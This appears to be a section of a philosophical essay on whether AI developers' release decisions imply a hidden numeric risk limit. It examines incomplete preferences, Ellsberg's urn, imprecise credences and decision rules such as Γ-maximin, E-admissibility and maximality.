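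Hill also points out that incomplete preferences arise naturally in groups. Suppose a board prefers an option only when all its directors do. If one director puts the risk at 0.02%, another puts it at 0.5%, and both have a break-even point of 0.1%, the first prefers releasing the model and the second prefers holding it back. The board then has no preference between the two options, even though each director's preferences are complete.

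An advocate of numeric limits can reply that the axioms describe how a careful decision-maker ought to choose, so evidence that companies fall short of them is a criticism of the companies. Ramsey came to a similar view of his own theory in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript that replaces his earlier psychological reading of probability with a condition of consistency for people who aim to maximise expected value.

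The case for treating transitivity as a norm is strong. Suppose you would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay £1 to swap C for A. You would end up with what you started with, £1 poorer, and someone could repeat the swaps with you. Completeness is harder to defend in this way, because a person who has no preference between two things can decline to swap them. Many philosophers think that rationality constrains people's judgements without requiring them to have a judgement about everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other rules.

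When people's preferences are incomplete, many different limits are usually consistent with them. Directors who can't compare an earlier cure with a risk of losing control of AI could consistently adopt a limit of 0.1% or 0.001%. If someone presses them for a figure and they choose 0.01%, they are making a new decision rather than disclosing one they had already made.

### Ellsberg's urn

People can also have firm preferences that are inconsistent with any single probability. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before drawing one ball at random, you choose between bets A and B, then between bets C and D. In the table, b is your probability of drawing a black ball.

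| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 | £33.33 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £0 | £100 × b |
| C | £100 | £0 | £100 | £100 × (1 − b) |
| D | £0 | £100 | £100 | £66.67 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B makes sense only if b is less than 1/3, and preferring D to C makes sense only if 1 − b is less than 2/3, which means b is more than 1/3. No value of b satisfies both. Valuing money in an unusual way can't explain these preferences, because each bet pays either £100 or nothing.

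These choices break the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing under both A and B, and £100 under both C and D, so it should not affect the choice within either pair. If the yellow column is ignored, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. People who choose A and D seem to be avoiding unknown odds. They know that A wins with 30 balls and D with 60, whereas B could win with any number from 0 to 60, and C with any number from 30 to 90.

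An AI developer may feel the same way about models. Suppose it can release a well-studied model with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe or an equally useful new one whose risk could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. It may release the well-studied model because it prefers a risk it understands, without believing that the new model's risk is above 0.1%. An observer who assumes that the developer maximises expected value would then wrongly infer that it does believe this.

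Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability is a poor way to describe this sort of ignorance. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You could put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But depending on the three unseen sides, the die could have anywhere from one to four sides with stars. Lohn uses "Belief" for the strength of the evidence in favour of an outcome, here 1/6, and "Plausibility" for what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, here 4/6.

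These measures also make sense of Ellsberg's urn. The evidence guarantees that A wins with 30 balls and B with none, so A has a Belief of 1/3 and B of zero. D has a Belief of 2/3 and C of 1/3. Someone who always picks the bet with the higher Belief will therefore choose A over B and D over C. This rule is consistent and doesn't depend on a probability for black.

Lohn thinks that uncertainty about existential risk from AI is mostly ignorance rather than randomness. A 25% estimate could come from an expert who has strong evidence and is 75% certain that there will be no catastrophe. It could also come from an expert who has almost no evidence, but whose limited evidence favors no catastrophe by three to one. The second expert's Belief in catastrophe would be 0.1%, and its Plausibility 99.7%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as for a probability.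 A developer that published only a probability would leave out much of what outsiders need to know.

The advocate again replies that the sure-thing principle is a norm, and that people who choose A and D should correct themselves as they would correct an arithmetic error. But unlike people who make arithmetic errors, they can give a reason for what they did, which is that they wanted to know the odds. Even if the reason is bad, they acted on it, so a probability inferred from their choice would misdescribe them.

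### Choosing "as if"

Even if a company satisfied all of Savage's axioms, his theorem would show only that it chose as if it had certain probabilities in mind. For example, a company that copied its main rival's release decisions might behave exactly like one with a risk limit of 0.1% without anyone there having thought about risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports an objection from several philosophers that a person's preferences might satisfy the axioms but have little to do with their actual beliefs. A different formula might also fit the same choices and describe their thinking better. For example, someone could score each danger by squaring its ordinary probability, so that a 1% risk scores 0.0001, and then weight outcomes by the square root of the score. She would make the same choices as a person who uses ordinary probabilities, even though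 her scores are quite different.

According to the encyclopedia, expected value is still the best explanation of such a pattern of choices, so it is reasonable to take the probabilities as the person's beliefs. This is plausible for someone whose many choices all fit expected value and have no simpler explanation. It is much less plausible for a developer with a short record of decisions that competition, habit or the state of the budget would explain equally well.

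The argument for a hidden number also depends on using "preference" in two senses. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the company's preferences are automatically complete, because it has to do one thing or the other. But then the probability derived from its choices only summarizes what it does, and the company has no further fact about itself to disclose. If a preference is a judgement, the probability could be a belief the company holds but has not disclosed. In that case its preferences may not be complete, because a company can act without having made the judgement.

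An advocate might point out that people living with a 1% risk are in the same danger whatever anyone at the company believes. This is a good reason to ask for an estimate of the danger, but it doesn't show that the company has a limit.

### Rules that use no probabilities

Many safety decisions follow rules that don't mention probability. A developer may require certain safeguards before any release, such as filters, user checks and protection against theft. European pollution law ties permits for large industrial plants to the "best available techniques", so the standard is what the best plants do rather than an acceptable number of deaths. The capability thresholds in most AI safety frameworks work in much the same way.

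Such rules can be a sensible response to ignorance. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues that people almost never know the relevant probabilities outside textbook cases with dice and coins. Even an expert's exact figure may be wrong. People also lack the mental capacity to give every possibility a probability. An engineer working on one part of a design, for example, temporarily takes the reliability of the other parts for granted. Hansson thinks it is often more useful to rule a danger out, or to keep it in mind as a possibility, than to give it a number.

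He gives the example of a man who checks a revolver, finds it empty, and says he knows it isn't loaded. If someone then points it at the man's head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. The man has gone from certainty to doubt because the stakes have changed, without learning anything new about the gun. A developer may similarly treat a danger as ruled out while planning an experiment, then take the same danger seriously when deciding on a release. It would be hard to say which attitude reflects the developer's "real" probability.

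Engineers have long had ways to handle dangers they can't quantify. They may apply a safety factor, such as building a beam to carry three times the expected load, or put several independent barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, argues that these practices manage uncertainty better than purely probabilistic analysis. He uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating the world as though it were a casino with known odds. He still considers probabilistic analysis useful, as long as other methods cover the dangers that have no meaningful probability.

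Even people who know the probabilities may have good reasons not to decide by expected value. The usual argument for expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. If seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, making them compulsory will almost certainly save lives, because chance evens out over so many accidents. Hansson thinks this argument fails for unique events, and fails completely for something like a nuclear war, because there is no long run in which to average it out. The argument fails for human extinction for the same reason.

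Fairness can be another reason. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical factory has a serious gas leak. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if she sends him in and 10 if she doesn't. Hansson thinks she could rationally refuse to send him. If she refuses, an observer who assumes that she maximises expected value will conclude that she values the repairman's life at more than eleven times a neighbour's, or that she doubts the figures. But she may value all lives equally and accept the figures, and still be unwilling to order someone to an almost certain death.

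The advocate can answer that any rule short of a complete ban permits some level of risk, whether or not its author knows the level. Hansson himself shows how to calculate such a level. Studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in the lifetime risk of death only if it is about 1 in 100 or more, while common proposals for a level too low to worry about start at 1 in 100,000. So if a chemical has no detectable effect at some dose, the permitted dose should be 1,000 times lower, assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. A regulator that chose a safety factor of 100 out of habit could be permitting a risk of 1 in 10,000 without having considered that figure.

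This calculation is harder for AI. A rule might require two safeguards, each of which stops 99 out of 100 attempts at misuse. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. If the same trick defeats both, one in 100 does. The danger also depends on how capable the model is, so the same rule might allow a 0.001% risk of catastrophe with this year's model and a 0.5% risk with next year's. These figures would describe the rule's effect in particular circumstances, but neither would be a limit, because a limit should stay the same when the danger rises.

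You could tell the rule's author how much risk the rule allows to find out whether she has a limit too. If she tightens the rule as soon as she hears that it allows 5%, she thinks 5% is too high. But she may have formed that view only when she heard the figure, and it doesn't commit her to a view about 0.5%.

People who think in terms of rights are in a similar position. Your right not to be killed doesn't forbid everyone else from driving in your town, so it must allow actions whose probability of killing you is small enough. Hansson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, observes that theories of rights give no principled way to decide how small that probability must be. A developer that reasons this way could, like Häggström with his taxi ride, reject a high risk and accept a tiny one without being able to say where between them the limit lies.

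### Weighing a risk and pricing it

Some advocates would say that a developer can't weigh a risk against a benefit without putting a figure on the risk. In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) uses the name "fallacy of pricing" for a closely related step, from "we have to weigh the risks of X against its benefits" to "we must put a price on the risks of X". His example, which the climate scientist Curry (2013) reprints in a blog post of the same title, is that he does not know whether he would prefer $8,000 or a better mark in maths for his child.

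A parent deciding whether to hire a tutor can consider how the child is doing, what else the family needs and whether the tutor is any good, and may decide differently the following year. Hansson says that spending to save lives also depends on the circumstances. Nobody can pay unlimited amounts, but what people will pay varies from case to case, so a general-purpose price is a poor guide. He also thinks that pricing lives makes moral dilemmas look like easy calculations, and that people decide better when they recognise a dilemma.

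A risk limit is a price in this sense, because it implies how bad a catastrophe is compared with the benefit. Hansson's objection therefore applies to a single limit meant to cover every model and situation, but it has much less force against a limit for a particular decision with particular benefits. For example, a father who pays $8,000 for a tutor has shown that he preferred the tutor to the money on that occasion, unless he couldn't decide and just picked one.

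The advocate can also say that a developer facing a dilemma should still explain its decision. Directors torn between curing diseases and risking everyone's lives can say so and describe what they weighed. But they could explain their reasons in full without giving a number.

### Which conclusions survive

These objections don't change the conclusion that a developer took a risk. It exposed people to whatever danger there was, whether it followed a checklist, avoided unknown odds or couldn't compare its options.

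The conclusion that a developer applied a limit holds for developers whose directors had a rough idea of the danger and would have stopped if it had looked much worse, though their limit may have been vague. People with incomplete preferences could apply such a limit, and so could people who choose A and D from Ellsberg's urn. A company that only checked whether its safeguards were in place did not necessarily apply one, since that check did not involve comparing the danger with a limit.

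The developer's conduct doesn't show that it applied a particular number. The advocate can still say that it ought to have had one, because the axioms are norms or because outsiders can't hold a company to a vague standard. But the advocate then gives up the fifth premise, that an unstated limit exists but is hidden, and the sixth premise, that developers should state a limit, needs its own support. In one respect, this position is easier to defend. A developer can answer the charge of concealment by saying that it has no number, but that reply doesn't address the charge that it should have chosen one before it put other people at risk.

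### Policies for a range of probabilities

Some critics would rather avoid the need for a number. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, propose that governments adopt policies compatible with a range of risk estimates that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability, and that all of them fail for extinction from AI. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction from AI. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022,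 the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record in forecasting. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Track records can't show who is right about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still put a one in a million risk at 1%.

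Their proposal works well for some decisions. Take the release with a benefit of 1, a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000, and a risk between 0.01% and 1%. Suppose a safeguard reduces the benefit by 0.02 and halves the risk. The lower risk is worth about 0.05 at the low end of the range and about 5 at the high end, so the developer should add the safeguard whichever estimate it believes. But it still has to decide whether to release the model. With the safeguard, the expected value of release ranges from about +0.9 to about −4, so neither releasing nor withholding the model is best across the whole range.

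The safeguard would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own test unless it had some other benefit, because it would waste money if the risk were negligible. A reader who commented on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader replied that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident in that judgment either.

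Narayanan and Kapoor kept to this approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommended making society more resilient to many kinds of AI failure rather than restricting who can build powerful systems. The forecasts they relied on in 2024 predate all the models that worried Hubinger and Christiano in 2026, so the old medians are weak evidence about the present danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the estimates have no solid basis holds up better. In May 2026, Lohn expected ignorance to remain the main source of uncertainty about existential risk from AI for some time.

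Their argument is about governments, however, and they allow that forecasts may help companies. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI because a liberal state should not limit anyone's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject. A company that holds back its own model doesn't restrict anyone else's freedom to build one. If it releases the model, it exposes other people to a risk based on its own disputed judgement that the risk is low, so by much the same principle the burden of proof should fall on the company.

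## Imprecise credences and how to decide with them

When a company's evidence fits a wide range of probabilities, often no option is best across the whole range, but the company still has to choose one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so. The rule matters to the implicit risk tolerance argument because two companies with the same evidence and values can make opposite decisions if they follow different rules.

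### Credal sets

A probability function gives every proposition a number from 0 to 1. Certainties get 1, and if two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. A single function can represent the beliefs of someone with a precise credence in every proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents imprecise credences with a set of probability functions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi calls a credal set. The set is like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion on every question. A person with imprecise credences believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view where they disagree.

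The lower probability of an event is the lowest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. (Strictly, they are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, since a set can approach a figure without reaching it.) If the probabilities of catastrophe in a company's credal set range from 0.01% to 2%, the lower probability is 0.01% and the upper probability is 2%. The upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so this company's lower probability of avoiding catastrophe is 98%. A precise credence is the special case in which the set has only one member.

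These two bounds can leave out part of what a person believes. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of someone who judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The probability of a win must then lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and the probability of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2. These bounds alone would allow a draw to be more likely than a win, which the person had ruled out. Similarly, a company could give the same range of risk for two models and still be sure that one is at least as dangerous as the other.

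Levi also requires a credal set to be convex, which means it contains every weighted average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* explains that he regards these averages as possible ways to resolve the disagreement, so a company torn between 0.01% and 2% must also allow 1%. But averaging can introduce beliefs that nobody held. Suppose one analyst thinks each of two safeguards has a 1/3 chance of failing, another thinks it is 2/3, and both think the failures are independent. Averaging their views equally gives each safeguard a 1/2 chance of failing and a 5/18 chance, or about 28%, that both fail. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 25%, so they are correlated under the averaged view.

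### Evidence too thin for a number

People might lack a precise credence because they are confused or haven't had time to think. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, makes the stronger claim that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes lack one. He says that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary on the available evidence. Walley, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly wrote that when there is little information, no amount of clever reasoning can be expected to reveal a most probable hypothesis.

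The philosopher James M. Joyce supports this with a distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Suppose you have watched a coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads. You have never seen a second coin tossed, and it may be biased either way. Your evidence is balanced between heads and tails for both coins, so a precise credence would probably be 0.5 for both, but you know far more about the coin you have watched. With credal sets, your credence in heads can be exactly 0.5 for the familiar coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the other. (A wide range doesn't always mean that evidence is scarce. Two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also produce one.)

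An imprecise credence can come from precise ones. Suppose attackers could use a company's model to cause a catastrophe only if both of its safeguards have a hole. Tests of each safeguard on its own put the chance of a hole at 2%, but nobody has found a way to test whether a hole in one makes a hole in the other more likely.

Each safeguard has a 2% chance of having a hole, so the chance that both do is at most 2%. It would be 2% if whatever weakened one safeguard always weakened the other. It is at least 0.01%, because the analysts know of a shared component that has a 0.01% chance of being faulty, and a fault there would open a hole in both. The company's evidence therefore fits any figure from 0.01% to 2%. If the safeguards were independent apart from this component, the figure would be about 0.05%, but the company has no evidence that they are.

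### Vague, averaged and unspoken credences

A credence is vague when its boundaries are unclear. "About 0.2%" is vague but fairly specific, while "between 0.01% and 2%" has exact boundaries but covers a wide range. A credence can be both vague and imprecise, as when someone puts a risk somewhere between tiny and a few per cent. Vague wording can also hide a precise credence. For example, a manager who writes "unlikely" may privately think the risk is 0.3%.

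An imprecise credence also differs from a probability distribution over probabilities. Suppose the analysts thought there was a 95% chance that 0.01% was the right figure and a 5% chance that 2% was. They could average the two,

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%,

and then decide exactly as if they had started with 0.11%. Members of a credal set have no weights, so the company has nothing to average.

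If it supplies the weights by treating every figure in the range as equally likely, the answer depends on how it writes the figures. If every percentage from 0.01% to 2% is equally likely, the average is about 1%. If it writes the same range as "1 in N" and treats every N from 50 to 10,000 as equally likely, the average is about 0.05%, roughly nineteen times lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar pair of quantities from climate science, the time that ice spends in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Each is the inverse of the other, so spreading your credence evenly over one means spreading it unevenly over the other.

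Some companies may decline to give a figure for less philosophical reasons. A company whose lawyers won't let it publish its estimate of 0.3% has a precise credence and is keeping it secret. Another may have a precise credence that it can't identify, just as people often can't say exactly how confident they are. Levi uses the image of a black box for this. A person who looks at a range of probabilities may be guessing which single probability is in the box. On Levi's own view, the box itself can contain many probabilities, all of which the person regards as permissible to use. (He calls such credences "indeterminate" and keeps "imprecise" for the case of one unknown probability, but many later writers use "imprecise" for both.)

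These two cases call for different choices among Ellsberg's urn bets. No single credence in black, known or unknown, justifies choosing both A and D. But Levi thinks a person with many permissible credences may choose both, because some of those credences favour A over B and others favour D over C.

### Four rules for one release

Suppose the benefit of releasing the model to everyone is 1 if all goes well, a catastrophe counts as −500, and holding the model back counts as 0. If p is the probability that both safeguards have a hole, the expected value of full release is

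(1 − p) × 1 − p × 500 = 1 − 501p.

The break-even probability is 1/501, or about 0.2%. Full release is worth about 0.95 if p is 0.01% and −9.02 if p is 2%, so the better decision differs across the credal set. Averaging wouldn't settle it either, because the result would depend on how the company's analysts write risks. The average would be 1% if they use percentages, and the company would hold the model back, but 0.05% if they use "1 in N", and the company would release it.

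**Γ-maximin** (gamma-maximin) picks the option whose worst expected value across the credal set is highest. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares this to a game against nature, in which an opponent chooses the probability that hurts you most. The worst expected value of full release is −9.02 and that of holding back is 0, so under this rule the company must hold back.

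Γ-maximin is less extreme than judging each option by its worst possible outcome. A company that did that would never release a model with any chance of causing a catastrophe, whereas Γ-maximin permits full release once the upper probability drops below 0.2%. But the decision then depends only on the upper probability. If one more analyst persuades the company to raise it from 0.15% to 0.25%, the decision changes, even if that analyst has the weakest evidence of anyone.

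Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You rank the probabilities by how reliable they are, discard those below a threshold, and judge each option by its worst expected value under the rest, though someone still has to choose the threshold. If the company discarded every figure above 0.1% as unreliable, the worst expected value of full release would be about 0.5, and the company would release the model.

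**The Hurwicz rule**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst case with the best. If α is the weight on the worst case, full release scores

α × (−9.02) + (1 − α) × 0.95.

The score is above zero only if α, the weight on the worst case, is less than about 9.5%. A company that uses a weight of 5% gets a score of about +0.45 and releases the model, while one that uses 20% gets about −1.04 and holds back. With a weight of 100% the rule becomes Γ-maximin, and with a weight of zero it depends only on the best case. The weight measures how cautious the company is, not how likely it thinks the worst figure is to be right.

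Levi's rule, **E-admissibility** (the E stands for expectation), permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one member of the credal set. Full release is best under every member below 0.2%, and holding back is best under every member above 0.2%, so the rule permits either.

Levi lets people use a further test to choose among the permitted options, such as which has the better worst case. With that test the company would hold back, as it would under Γ-maximin. Levi (1999, *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*) insists that such tests express a person's goals and values and "do not reflect any judgments about the probabilities". So a company that holds back out of caution has not decided that the risk is 2%.

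**Maximality** permits an option unless a single rival has a higher expected value under every member of the set. Walley favoured this rule, and the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* calls it a natural generalisation of maximising expected value. Neither full release nor holding back beats the other under every member, so maximality also permits both. Bewley's theory makes the same comparison but, unlike maximality, then favours the status quo. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree.

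### Adding a staged release

Suppose the company could also release the model to a few thousand customers and expand access slowly. This reduces the benefit to 0.3. If both safeguards have a hole, staff would notice in time to prevent a catastrophe in about 60% of cases, so the risk is about 40% of the risk from a full release. The expected value of a staged release is about 0.3 − 200p.

| Probability that both safeguards have a hole | No release | Staged release | Full release |
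|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0 | −0.70 | −1.51 |
| 2% | 0 | −3.70 | −9.02 |

A staged release is better than no release if p is below 0.15%. It is better than full release if

0.3 − 200p > 1 − 501p,

which means that p is above 0.7/301, or about 0.23%. Neither rival beats it across the whole range, so maximality permits it. To be the best of the three, it would have to beat both rivals at the same p, and no probability is both below 0.15% and above 0.23%. E-admissibility therefore forbids it. Γ-maximin also rejects it, because its worst value is −3.70, and the Hurwicz rule never selects it, whatever the weight.

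An option that is never best can still be the safest. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a certain payment of 0.4. The event's probability is between 25% and 75%. At any probability in that range, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so E-admissibility excludes the certain payment. Γ-maximin requires it, because either bet's expected value could be as low as 0.25.

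Is it a mistake to permit an option that is never best? Troffaes suggests that it may be, using an argument about lotteries. Applied to the release, it runs as follows. The board could draw lots, with a 40% chance of full release and a 60% chance of no release. This lottery has an expected value of

0.4 × (1 − 501p) = 0.4 − 200.4p,

which is higher than that of a staged release by almost 0.1 across the whole range. If the board is willing to choose a staged release, it should apparently be even more willing to draw lots.

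If every such lottery is available, maximality forbids the staged release too, and the two rules agree. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that people can choose such lotteries, but Levi thinks they are usually not all available. It is hard to imagine a board announcing that it had drawn lots over a risk of catastrophe. If a lottery isn't a serious option, a board may have some reason to settle for the staged release.

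Levi also objects that maximality depends only on which of two options is better under each probability, not on how good each option is. Suppose the benefit of the staged release rose from 0.3 to 0.5. It would then be the best of the three options for any p between about 0.17% and 0.25%, so E-admissibility would permit it. Maximality permits the staged release with either benefit, so the improvement doesn't change the result.

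E-admissibility also has an odd result: it permits the staged release when the only alternative is full release or holding back, but forbids it when both are available. The staged release is better than holding back when p is low, and better than full release when p is high. Someone who maximised expected value with a single probability would never choose this way, because an option that beats each alternative separately is the best of the three. Levi accepts this result, holding that someone who chooses a permitted option isn't committed to thinking it the best.

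### What the decision reveals

The rules permit the following options, although the company's beliefs and values are the same in every row.

| Rule | No release | Staged release | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Yes | No | No |
| Hurwicz, 5% weight on the worst case | No | No | Yes |
| Hurwicz, 20% weight on the worst case | Yes | No | No |
| E-admissibility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

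Suppose two companies agree about the evidence and about how bad a catastrophe would be, but disagree about how much caution to show when the evidence doesn't settle the probability. One follows Γ-maximin and holds its model back, while the other uses the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 5% and releases an identical model. An observer who knows their values, and assumes each has a single probability in mind, will wrongly conclude that the first company puts the risk above 0.2% and the second puts it below.

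If a company's credence is imprecise, its decision depends on its attitude to uncertainty as well as its beliefs and values. So even an observer who knew those values exactly could not infer the company's probability from its decision.

Sometimes a second decision would show that a company was not acting on a single probability. Suppose the company that follows Γ-maximin has held its model back, and an outside laboratory offers to examine the safeguards. The examination costs 0.1. If both safeguards have a hole, the laboratory will find them, which would be worth 100 because other developers use the same safeguards. The examination's expected value is 100p − 0.1, so it is worth buying if p is above 0.1%. But at the bottom of the company's range for p, the expected value is −0.09, so under Γ-maximin the company turns the offer down. A single probability would have to be below 0.1% to explain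 this refusal and above 0.2% to explain why the company held the model back.

Better evidence can make the rules agree. Suppose the company develops a test of both safeguards together. A model always passes if at least one safeguard is sound, and has a 5% chance of passing if both have a hole. The new model passes. The company updates its imprecise credence by applying Bayes' theorem to each member of the set, so 2% becomes about 0.1% and 0.01% becomes about 0.0005%. Every member is now below the break-even probability, and all four rules choose full release. In this example, the rules can disagree only if the break-even probability lies inside the range. Outsiders can therefore infer more about a company's view of the risk from a release when the evidence is good, though that is also when they least need to infer it.

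### What the permissive rules leave open

E-admissibility and maximality permit both releasing the model and holding it back, so they don't settle what the company should do. The philosopher Jon Williamson complains that imprecise credences lead to this kind of paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this misses the point, because one reason for using imprecise credences is to represent options that can't be compared. If the evidence doesn't favour either option, a rule that picked one would have to do so on some other basis.

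This is a good reply when the choice affects only the person making it. Someone choosing between two holidays with unpredictable weather can just pick one. But when a company decides whether to release a dangerous model, most of the people who could die have no say. They can fairly ask why the company chose the option that put them at risk, and "our rule permitted it" is a poor answer if the rule equally permitted the alternative.

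The permissive rules can also be very lenient. If the company's range ran from 0.01% to 90%, E-admissibility would still permit full release, because one probability below 0.2% is enough. One optimistic analyst can therefore license a release under E-admissibility, just as one pessimistic analyst can stop it under Γ-maximin. A company that wanted to go ahead would have an incentive to keep an optimistic analyst on staff and little to gain from research that might rule out the low figures.

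These rules also let a company use different probabilities in separate decisions, and Levi sees no obligation to use the same one. A company could release its own model in March on the ground that the risk may be only 0.05%, then urge the government in April to block a rival's identical model because the risk may be 1%. The rules would permit both choices, since each is best under some probability in the set. Because the rules permit so much, outsiders would struggle to tell when a company had broken them, whereas they could check whether it had kept to a risk limit.

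People who favour imprecise credences recognise this difficulty. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, who prefers them to precise ones, considered how E-admissibility and Walley's rule might apply to climate decisions and reached largely negative conclusions. Critics such as Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, take the lack of a satisfactory rule as a reason to reject imprecise credences.

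A company can use a further principle to choose among the permitted options, as Levi suggests, but the principle needs its own defence. If the company releases because that is more profitable, it breaks neither of the permissive rules, but the people it puts at risk are unlikely to accept profit as a reason. It could instead accept the burden of proof and hold back whenever the evidence doesn't settle whether to release. This is a principle of fairness, and a company could adopt it without believing that the risk is close to 2%.

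Even that principle is harder to apply if holding back is dangerous too. Suppose a careless rival will release a similar model unless the company's release takes the rival's customers, and the chance that the rival's model causes the same catastrophe is between zero and 3%. If the company's release would remove the rival's risk entirely, the worst expected value is −15 for holding back and −9.02 for full release. Under Γ-maximin, the most cautious of the four rules, the company would now release its model.

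## Whether imprecise credences are rational

A company that declines to give a probability because its evidence fits a wide range is assuming that a rational decision-maker may have imprecise credences. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that a perfectly rational decision-maker never has them. If he is right, a company that has only a range falls short of perfect rationality, however thin its evidence is.

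Elga rejects ranges of confidence because of how someone who has them might bet, though he admits that they are tempting. In his example, a stranger comes up to you in the street and takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? No exact figure seems right, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

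### Elga's two bets

Let H be any claim to which you assign a range of probabilities, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you bet A and then, as soon as you accept or decline it, offers you bet B.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

You know about both bets in advance, your opinion about H stays the same, and you care only about money and value every dollar equally. If p is the probability of H, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive if p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so someone with a precise credence will accept at least one of the bets.

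If your credence ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. E-admissibility and maximality therefore let you refuse A and then B, which leaves you with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this. He gives no argument for this premise beyond asking readers to imagine the case vividly. Levi considered a similar case and saw nothing irrational in it.

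Elga looks for a rule that would forbid refusing both bets, and finds a fault in each candidate. One candidate is to treat the range as if it were its midpoint, here 45%, which would lead you to accept both bets. It would also require you to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45% seems too thin to justify that exact price.

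You could also let your actions narrow your range of probabilities. Refusing A makes sense only if H is at least 60% likely, so after refusing it you would drop every probability below 60% and then accept B. Elga objects that, under this rule, putting on a rain poncho should make you confident that it will rain, even though your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

You could also leave your beliefs alone and plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. If someone offers her B on its own, she may refuse it. If she has just refused A, she must accept B to keep her plan, even though her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both cases. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He makes much the same objection to the idea that each refusal is rational but the pair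 is not. Some philosophers disagree about plans, because people who keep them sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who don't.

### Thinking ahead

Elga originally believed that Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, also allowed people to refuse both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule against him in *Unsharp sharpness* by working backwards from the second bet. Suppose the range is 10% to 80%. If you have accepted A, accepting B gives you a certain $5, while refusing it leaves you with a worst-case expected value of −$5, so you would accept. If you have refused A, B has a worst-case expected value of −$7.50, so you would refuse that too. You can foresee this when someone offers you A, so you are choosing between $5 and nothing, and you accept.

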